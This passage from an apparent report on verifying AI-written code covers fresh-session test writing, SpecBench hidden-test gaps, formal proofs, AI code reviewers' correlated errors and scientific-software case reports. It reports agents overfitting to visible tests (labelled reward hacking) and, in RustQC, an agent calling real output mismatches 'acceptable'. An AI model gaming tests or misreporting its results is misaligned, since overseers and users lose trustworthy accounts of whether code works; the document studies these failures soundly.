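### What a fresh session noticed

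Sion and April studied whether tests are better when someone other than the builder writes them. They used three small services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the service for documents and payments themselves, while two AI models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote the services for room bookings and equipment loans. The services had 46 seeded faults in total, each a single edit that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught. The researchers registered their two main comparisons before running the experiment.

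Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times from the specification and the visible tests, and wrote its own tests. All 15 programs passed every hidden test, so the evaluation gap was zero and there were no real faults to find. The experiment therefore compares how well different sets of tests caught the seeded faults.

Other sessions then wrote tests without seeing the builder's conversation or tests. Some saw only the specification, some saw it together with the code, and some wrote tests from the specification first and added more after reading the code. The sessions that read the code also received up to six mutants their tests had missed.

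| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Fresh session, same model, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Fresh session, same model, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Fresh session, same model, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
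| Fresh session, GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

With 46 faults and five runs, each set of tests had 230 chances to catch a fault. The builder's tests missed 34 of them, and the tests from the best fresh sessions missed 10. Of the 46 faults, the fresh sessions did better on 11, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34 (p = 0.006).

One seeded fault would break the payment rule by tying each payment key to the login session instead of the customer. A customer who lost the connection, logged in again and retried would then pay twice. The builder had written this part correctly every time but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one, in paging through documents, in all ten attempts, while the fresh sessions caught them in six of ten.

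The builder's tests had a mutation score of about 95% but missed 15% of the seeded faults. Most automatically generated mutants are cruder than a fault such as a key tied to the wrong thing, so a high mutation score is only moderately reassuring.

The advantage of a fresh session was also uneven. On the loans service, the builder and all the fresh sessions on its model caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. None of the sets of tests in the experiment, including those by GPT-5.5, caught the fifteenth.

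It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the fresh start. The builder wrote its tests while building the service, but the other sessions only tested, used 67,000 to 126,000 extra tokens per service, and in most cases received surviving mutants as hints. A builder given the same extra tokens and hints might have caught more faults too. The experiment is good evidence for adding a separate testing session, but weaker evidence that the session works because it is independent.

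Using another provider's model brought no benefit. GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh sessions of the builder's own model on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April point out that they compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may have been the weaker tester. Using a second provider also doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Research cited in Tan's *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

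Starting from the specification had another advantage, at least for the builder's own model. The researchers deliberately left some points in the documents and payments specification open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. A shop's owner would want that question raised before a customer's app sends an empty key. Fresh sessions on the builder's model raised it in three of five runs when they saw only the specification, and in all five when they saw the specification first and then the code. They never raised it when they saw the code from the start, perhaps because the code already contained an answer. Neither the builder nor GPT-5.5 raised it, although GPT-5.5 also saw the specification first.

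### When the test is wrong

Independent tests can also reject good code. Between 0.7% and 2.3% of the fresh sessions' tests, depending on the setup, were false oracles, which treat correct behaviour as a failure. Most of these required something that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode.

Even low rates like these can cause trouble if a single failure blocks a release. If each test has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a set of 100 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one bad test (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰).

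The software that ran the tests was a much larger source of error in the experiment. Some tests take a list of inputs and run once for each. The researchers' software called these tests without any input, so they failed on every program, including the correct reference versions. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed invalid. When the same model tested from the specification first and then the code, a release gate that blocked any program with a failed test would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. That number fell to eight after the researchers ran the affected tests properly, and to two when they counted only tests that the reference program passed.

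With the faulty harness, a rejection gave a reviewer almost no information about the code. The builder handled the invalid tests better than the gate did. In one booking run, it traced the failures to test functions "called without their arguments" and left its correct code alone. No builder broke a working program because of an invalid test. Sion and April conclude that a person should see which tests the builder disputes and why, instead of only a verdict to block the release. They couldn't measure how often the gate would stop a faulty program, because the builder never produced one.

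### Larger programs

Current agents can easily build services with ten precise requirements. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 much larger tasks, ranging from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Its visible tests check one feature at a time, while its hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. The specification already requires these combinations, so the hidden tests add no new requirements.

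In one task, agents build a database. The visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code then couldn't find the columns the joining code had added. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A payment page could fail in the same way if it handled retries and refunds correctly on their own but charged the customer again when the app retried a refund.

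Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the task, but they did much worse on the hidden ones as programs grew. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the two pass rates. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

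The agents used models from early 2026 or before, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so current agents would probably do better. Stronger models had smaller gaps in the experiment, but none closed the gap completely. Giving agents more attempts to improve their code didn't reliably close it either.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent optimised for the tests at the expense of what the user wanted. But that label also covers much ordinary failure. Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they examined, and combining features is harder than building them one by one. When they let agents see tests of combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so on that task the agents could combine features when the tests required it. On a compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed.

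Whatever the cause, an agent's report that all tests pass was a good sign that the small services worked, but it was nearly useless for the largest SpecBench programs. A team that can't write a full set of hidden tests should at least write some that combine features, because those programs most often broke when features were combined.

### Four gaps and a contract

Tests compare a program with its specification, but things can also go wrong in several other places. Sion and April identify four gaps between what people need and what happens in use. The payment examples in the table are illustrative.

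| Gap | What it separates | Payment example | What can narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the specification | The specification counts database rows, but customers care about card charges | A person's approval of what the team must demonstrate |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | The program ties keys to login sessions | Independent tests and proofs |
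| Evaluation | The visible tests and the specification | The visible tests never include a new login before a retry | Tests that the builder can't see |
| Model | Assumptions about the world and actual use | The app creates a new key for each retry | Monitoring after release |

The Verification Contract is a proposed document that sets out what a team must demonstrate before it releases the software. Under each requirement, it lists guarantees, which are claims a test could show to be false, and the evidence each guarantee needs. An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before anyone writes the code, so the builder can't adjust the claims to suit the program.

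One requirement in their sample contract is that users can read only the documents they own. The guarantees rule out reaching another user's document through a direct link, a list, a search, page-by-page browsing or an export. The evidence includes tests over sequences of requests and a mutation test, which introduces faults into the access checks and requires the tests to detect every one. The sample also lists as an open question whether administrators may read everything. A contract like this would have caught the flaw in the receipt page described earlier, which let a customer open somebody else's receipt by typing its name.

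After testing, the reviewer receives a report that lists each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. It gives no overall score, because Sion and April know of no empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number. The builder sees only examples of failures, so it can't fit its code to the tests.

The contract is attractive in practice because its length depends on the number of requirements and risks. A reviewer who can't read 20,000 lines of code may still be able to read two pages of guarantees. But nobody has yet shown that reviewers would notice a missing or badly worded guarantee. The experiment never used a contract, and its testing sessions received the specification directly. Tan makes the general point that approval of a precise version of a requirement is a recorded act, not proof that the version captures what people need.

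### Proofs written by AI

A test covers one input at a time, and even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values. A formal proof can cover them all. It is a step-by-step derivation of a property of the program, written in mathematical language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

It matters much less who writes a proof than who writes a test, because a checker verifies the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that an AI can safely hallucinate while writing a proof, because the checker will reject an invalid one and the AI will have to try again. An agent's tests of its own code are weak evidence, but its proof about that code is as good as anyone else's, provided that the agent didn't choose what to prove.

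Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library enormous numbers of random inputs to check for crashes. The team then turned the expected result of each test into a theorem.

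According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude wrote proofs for 239 test programs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them. The theorem is that the test program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code). The project took a few weeks.

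The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. It also reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overrun the program's memory. A failed proof attempt can therefore still be useful, because the step that can't be proved may point to a real fault.

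Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, but a reviewer only needs to read the theorem and the list of assumptions, which are far shorter, and to trust the checker.

### What a proof leaves open

The theorem about the 123 libraries concerns crashes and similar failures. A payment library could satisfy it and still charge every customer twice. As EconoTimes notes, the proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a method of compressing data, follows its published standard. That comes closer to showing that software does its job, but it was possible because engineers had written a precise standard decades earlier, and few shops have anything as precise for their payments.

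The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, which does one thing at a time, running with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program, so their proofs don't assume that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

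*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes one programmer's test of how much such assumptions matter in practice. The programmer tested lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in the proof language Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran the program about 106 million times.

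It found no memory errors in the verified code, an excellent result for a kind of software with a long history of them. It found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program depends on, where a very large number could wrap around to a small one and make the program reserve too little memory. The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, for which nobody had written proofs. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

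The theorem about compression also shows that a true statement can require too little. A program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The lean-zip project proved other properties too, but a reviewer who saw only this theorem might not notice that it doesn't require the output to be smaller.

When an AI writes the mathematical description of the software as well as the proof, a valid proof may still not show that the code is correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe one of Anthropic's software kits in formal languages. This led to 16 sets of fixes, some for race conditions, and Tolmach and Klaus consider it an excellent way to find bugs. But the proofs apply to the description, so they don't establish that the code is correct if the description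 differs from the code or omits a requirement. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the assumptions.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the phrase. A reviewer who hears it should ask for the theorem, the assumptions and a list of the parts of the program the proof covers.

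### From a written rule to something a machine can check

The payment rule can do more than sit in an agent's prompt. Suppose a second session, which hasn't seen the code, turns it into a property:

charges(u, k) ≤ 1 for every user u and every key k

This has the same weakness as the compression theorem, because a page that never charges anyone satisfies it. The session therefore adds that charges(u, k) must equal 1 whenever the app receives the message "payment successful" for u and k. It also has to define "charges". A sensible definition counts entries on the customer's card statement, which settles the ambiguity about database rows.

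Writing the property down raises questions for the shop's owner, such as what should happen if the same key arrives with a different amount, and how long the server must store a key. The owner's answers belong in the specification and in the rules file, where they will help the next agent that edits the payment code.

The second session can now write hidden tests. Some will be single examples, such as a lost reply followed by a retry. Others can use property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random sequences of payments, lost replies, new logins and retries, and checks both parts of the property after each one. Nobody then has to think of testing a customer who logs in again before retrying, as long as the tool can include logins in its sequences.

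Simultaneous retries are the best candidate for a proof, because they cause harm only during a brief interval that random tests may seldom hit. A proof would cover every order in which the two requests' steps could occur. The proofs for the 123 libraries assumed one thread, so they don't show how well an AI would manage such a proof, although it is encouraging that Cherny's fixes included race conditions. If the database already refuses a second payment with the same key, the proof can rely on that and only has to show that the code contacts the card company only after the database has accepted the key.

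Even that proof would assume that the app reuses its key when it retries and that the card company makes one charge for each request. The team can check those assumptions only once the app is in use, for example by comparing the card company's list of charges with the shop's orders every night. Two charges for one order would mean that an assumption was wrong, and the team could refund the customer before the customer noticed.

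## Independent review, and whether confidence tracks quality

Tests and proofs check only what somebody thought to specify. A reviewer can also question the specification, notice a missing safeguard, or ask why the mobile checkout bypasses the module that attaches payment keys. But review helps only if reviewers have time to look for faults, find them, and don't share the author's blind spots.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

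Many teams now have another AI model review each change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. Every patch had passed its benchmark's ordinary tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the results classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model had the bug report and the code, could write and run its own tests, and worked at a low, medium or high effort setting.

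| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium | At high | Correct patches rejected, by effort | Cost per review at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2, 2, 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2, 3, 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2, 7, 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

In the invented example from earlier, 800 of 1,000 payment changes are correct. If Opus at medium effort reviewed them with these error rates, its approval should raise a reader's confidence in a change from 80% to 89%, and its rejection should lower it to 30%. The review is useful, but 89% is far below the 97.5% that the hidden tests gave in the same example.

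An approval doesn't always mean the model checked anything. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without producing any reasoning first, and six of them were wrong. Across all the models, every review without reasoning ended in approval.

Some of the approvals that the table counts as wrong may have been reasonable. Shen and colleagues had a language model compare the stricter tests with the bug reports. It classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the report for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and as not required for 32. Opus also seemed to have memorized many of Django's official fixes during training, so its results could differ on a shop's private code.

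Defects that researchers plant may be easier to find. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a benchmark of AI-written scientific code in which eight models reviewed 47 planted defects and 69 sound changes. Each model caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The model that caught 46 defects also rejected 40 sound changes. At these error rates, its approval would raise confidence in a payment change from 80% to about 99%, but its rejection would lower it only to 70%. Such a strict reviewer could suit payment code if a person has time to examine everything it rejects.

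Older models found fewer of the defects in real pull requests. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine review systems, including some built on GPT-5.2, on 174 pull requests that each contained a known defect. The best system found about a third of the defects. However, the projects had merged all these pull requests, so any human reviewers had missed the defects, and finding a third of them would be a useful contribution. One weakness is that the benchmark traces each defect to the pull request that last edited the faulty lines, which may not be where the defect began.

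In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight AI models each caught between 15% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do. People and models seem to miss different things, which is a good reason to use both.

A written rule can also help a reviewer who doesn't know the business. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year calculation, in every run. But its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% for code that broke a convention of its field, such as an insurance calculation that assumed every year has 365 days. A reviewer can't recognize this kind of error from the code alone, so a team should give rules like the payment rule to the reviewer as well as to the agent that writes the code.

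Measurements of how many faults people find in agents' code are scarcer, so it isn't clear whether human or AI reviewers find more.

### More code and less review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 developers were producing about twice as many pull requests as before, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

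| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

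Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before.

A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo all of it. A shop that finds it has charged a customer twice may instead refund the customer and write a small fix, which counts as a new pull request. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

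The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays stable. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, and customers are affected by the number of faults that reach them, not by the share of pull requests that cause them. The comparison between AI-written and other pull requests can't show which were later reverted more often, because it records only whether a pull request was itself a revert.

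He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written change. The developer was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But the data didn't show whether the fix touched the same files, and a fault that appears only when two retries coincide might take months to surface.

Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. On pull requests that showed signs of AI use, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines by June 2026 as in early 2024. On other pull requests, they were writing 46% as many. In the open-source sample of *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people produced with AI closed without explicit review.

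When people review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more comments than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. The overall decline there came from the volume of work. "We review our code" could describe either a careful discussion or one of many approvals given without comment.

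### When a second opinion counts

A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses. Engineers once hoped to get a similar benefit by having separate teams write the same program, since one version might work where another failed. In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs were reliable, averaging fewer than one failure per thousand inputs.

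Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The students had worked separately, but several made equivalent mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. Simultaneous retries are probably a similarly hard part of handling payments, so an author and a reviewer could both overlook them even if they worked separately.

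Goldman (2001) makes a related argument about experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* Suppose one expert has already endorsed a claim. How much a second endorsement adds depends on this ratio, stated here for two code reviewers:

P(second approves | first approves, code correct) ÷ P(second approves | first approves, code faulty)

If the second reviewer approves whatever the first approves, the second approval is certain whether the first reviewer is right or wrong, so it adds nothing. Goldman compares such people to followers who repeat whatever their guru believes. Even without complete independence, the second approval counts for something as long as it is more likely when the first reviewer is right than when the first reviewer is wrong.

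AI reviewers may be far from independent. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) warn in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that nine model judges can be worth about two independent votes. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, in which Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

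The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that all the models were wrong on the same items. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. With nine judges, the result is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

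Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from two companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found somewhat more independence in a different panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

Neither experiment tested code review, and Kohli notes that the correlation could differ there. Some of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't fully explain the correlation, because the panel was worth only 1.99 votes on another task with more definite answers.

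The experiment by Shen and colleagues provides a little evidence about code. A bug in their software left three patches out of the main sample, so the models reviewed them afterwards. Two of the three were wrong, and all three models accepted both at every effort level. If the nine reviews of each patch had been independent, with the acceptance rates in the table above, a wrong patch would have passed all nine about 0.7% of the time. Two patches are too few to establish a rate, and all the reviewers were Claude models, but the result is what one would expect if some faults are hard for all of them to detect.

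Correlation greatly reduces the value of a second AI reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 47% of faulty payment changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 22% of the faults. If the misses have a correlation of φ, the figure is:

P(both miss) = p² + φp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 47% of the faults and their misses have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the two together miss about 32%. The second reviewer therefore catches another 15% of all the faults, instead of the 25% expected if their misses were independent.

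Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that adding reviewers helps only to the extent that the reviewers differ. They recommend combining models from different developers with formal checks, repeated computations and human reviewers. For the payment page, a program that counts charges on a test card would probably add more than a third model reading the same code. Starting from different information can also help, as it seemed to when Sion and April's fresh sessions caught more seeded faults than the builder's own tests.

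They also propose auditing AI reviewers by having experts examine a random sample of the work those reviewers accepted, and repeating the audit whenever the models change. If experts examined 100 accepted payment changes and found no faults, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of accepted changes were faulty, provided the experts would have noticed any faults. Unlike a count of reverts, the audit doesn't depend on a customer discovering the fault first.

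### Checking an argument instead of the code

Reviewers with too much code to read might do better to read a short argument for why the code works. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy, Babikian and Chechik, 2026) proposes a way to make such arguments easier to check. It assumes that the agent's explanation is untrustworthy, so it treats every statement in the explanation as a hypothesis.

The agent writes a kind of assurance case, dividing the claim that the program does its job into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check. Software then tests whether the smaller claims imply the larger ones and verifies as many of the smallest claims as it can. Everything it can't confirm goes into a checklist for the reviewer. If every item on the checklist is true, the program meets its specification.

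For the payment page, software might confirm that every request includes a key. The checklist would then contain the assumptions a proof would also leave unverified, such as whether the app reuses the key when it retries a request.

However, the agent also translates the requirements, and it can change them in the process. In Murphy and colleagues' example, a program flags bank accounts for possible money laundering, and the user asks for a risk score that is a whole number. The sample program can return a fraction, but the agent's formal version of the requirement allows any real number, so the program would pass an automatic check against that version. The user is supposed to catch such changes, because the checklist asks whether the formal version captures what they wanted. But a user can easily answer yes to such a general question without comparing every word.

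Murphy and colleagues describe this as work in progress and haven't yet tested whether reviewers find more faults with it. A fair test would include arguments that sound convincing but leave out a necessary claim, such as one about simultaneous retries. A reviewer who begins with the author's argument is also more likely to think about the problem in the author's terms, which makes the review less independent. Reviewers could reduce that risk by listing the ways a payment might go wrong before they read the argument.

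### What developers believe and what they do

Stack Overflow (2026) surveyed developers about how far they trust AI output at work. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify it, and 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks. Another 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 12.3% don't trust it for most work. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

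Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of that increase may come from a change in the question's wording. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the earlier survey asked about trust in the accuracy of AI tools, which 33% trusted and 46% distrusted. Someone who distrusts AI but checks its work could truthfully have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026.

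It is sensible to trust output that can be verified, but the question doesn't measure how often people verify it. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. In the same survey, 79% reported using AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, so some of their checking may depend on AI.

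Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% start with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% require more evidence before approving them. If still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written pull requests, they were also less inclined to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more inclined to rely on working through critical cases themselves.

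These answers describe what people say they do, and someone with twice as many pull requests to review may not be able to do it. Experiments that record decisions have more mixed results. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Whether they were told that a person or an AI had written it made no detectable difference, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

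That finding suggests that a rule that keeps changes small and simple could help reviewers find faults, even if it doesn't make the agent's code more correct. Agents may need such a rule, because the AI-written changes that He and colleagues studied were about 56% larger than the others.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a smaller laboratory study in which knowing where the code came from did help. The 28 developers were poor at recognising machine-generated code, but when told that the code was machine-generated, they searched and verified more and repaired it more successfully. These developers had to repair the code, while those in Singh's study only had to accept or reject it, which may explain the different results.

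The best-known evidence that confidence and quality can diverge comes from an older study by Perry and colleagues. They gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant based on a 2022 model and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. Today's models write much better code, so the finding about security may no longer hold. The finding about confidence could still matter, because people may be just as confident whether the assistant is good or bad.

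### Would a rules file change a reviewer's mind?

In the closest experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code that contained security flaws. Telling them to focus on security made them more likely to find a flaw, but adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it matched the flaws in the code. These developers used the checklist to guide their own reviews. Nobody appears to have tested how reviewers respond to learning that the code's author had a rules file, or to seeing a badge that advertises one.

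*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a label identifying AI-written code can become a substitute for testing. A badge for good practice might have the same effect, perhaps a stronger one, because it is reassuring. But a rules file might improve a review, since someone who reads the payment rule may think to test a retry.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving developers a mixture of correct and faulty payment changes, all written by the same agent with the same rules. The researchers would randomly choose what accompanies each change:

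- nothing
- a neutral project document of the same length as the rules file
- a badge stating that the agent followed best practices
- the rules file itself
- the results of hidden tests

Developers would decide whether to accept each change and estimate the probability that it is correct. The important measure is the gap between their average confidence in correct changes and in faulty ones. If the badge raises both by ten points, it makes reviewers more confident without making them better at telling good code from bad. If the rules file lowers their confidence in the faulty changes, it has helped them find the faults. The hidden tests show how much good evidence can widen the gap.

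The study would need about 390 decisions on faulty changes with the badge and another 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the badge raises acceptance of those changes from 50% to 60%. It would need somewhat more if each developer reviewed several changes, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) is a useful starting point because its published materials include code changes, AI recommendations with two levels of explanation, and participants' decisions and trust ratings.

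Researchers could run a simpler version with shoppers, showing them a payment page with or without a badge and asking how safe they think it is. They would also need to test whether the badge depends on the code, by adding a bug that charges customers twice to a certified page and recording how long the badge stays up.

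## Case reports from scientific software

Scientific software has to satisfy both peer reviewers, who may read the code, and the scientists who build on its results, most of whom never will. Its faults can also be harder to notice than a double charge on a customer's card, which appears on the bank statement. If a program overestimates how active a gene is, the researcher usually has no correct figure to compare it with.

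### Eight projects and their yardsticks

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, collects eight reports from people who used coding agents on scientific software, mostly in biology. OpenAI published the reports in July 2026. The agents ran on models that are now old, such as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

| Project | What the agents did | What people or agents compared the output with | Reported result |
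|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Sped up a simulator of DNA sequencing | The original program's output, byte for byte | 31% less runtime, identical output |
| cyvcf2 | Modernised how a library is built and released | The library's existing tests | Maintainers accepted the change |
| MHCflurry | Moved an immunology model to new machine-learning software | The old version's predictions for 315 cases | Agreement within a small tolerance |
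| hifiasm | Sped up a program that assembles genomes | The order of DNA fragments in the original's output | 25% less runtime on synthetic data, 15% on human data |
| RustQC | Replaced 15 quality-control tools with one program | The old tools' output on real data | Over 60 times faster, equivalent numbers |
| rustar-aligner | Rewrote a program that locates RNA fragments in a genome | The original program, STAR | 99.8% agreement |
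| HelixForge | Rebuilt a tool that inserts mutations into real DNA data | The requested mutations and an older tool | About 60 times faster, smaller errors |
| bayesm | Rewrote and extended a statistics package | The original packages and statistical checks | The rewrite passed; the extensions were faulty at first |

These results can't show how often such projects succeed. Li and colleagues gathered the reports after the work was done and did not reproduce every result. OpenAI also has an interest in a good outcome, and its employees wrote two of the reports and co-wrote a third.

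The failures in the reports are more credible, since a company selling a coding agent gains little by publicising them. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), the announcement accompanying the reports, acknowledges that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. Ewels, who led the RustQC project, found that the agent usually detected that its numbers differed from the old tools' but called the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". The first version took days to write, and matching the old tools' output took another month.

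Li and colleagues conclude that agents did best when someone could check the result against an outside reference. The cases differ mainly in how much of the output that reference covered.

### When every byte has to match

HI.SIM simulates reads, the short pieces of DNA sequence that a sequencing machine produces. Ho asked GPT-5.2, and later GPT-5.6, to make the program faster, and otherwise left the agent to work alone. The agent removed repeated calculations, grouped many small writes to disk, and copied sequences in blocks instead of one letter at a time.

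The original program was an excellent test oracle. Any difference in output counted as a failure, so the agent could not dismiss one as acceptable. But the agent also chose the test inputs, so its shortcuts could still fail on inputs it had not tested. Ho mentions one mistake in how the agent's version enlarged its memory buffers, which appeared only on reads with many insertions.

A shop could test a faster payment server similarly, by replaying a month of recorded requests through the old and new versions with test cards and comparing the results. This would reveal any new fault that those requests trigger. But if the old server charged customers twice after a lost reply, the new one would have to do the same to pass.

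### Following single reads through two programs

STAR works out where in the genome each RNA read came from. Many laboratories depend on it, but it no longer seems to be actively maintained. Ferguson and colleagues used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines in Rust and compared the two programs read by read.

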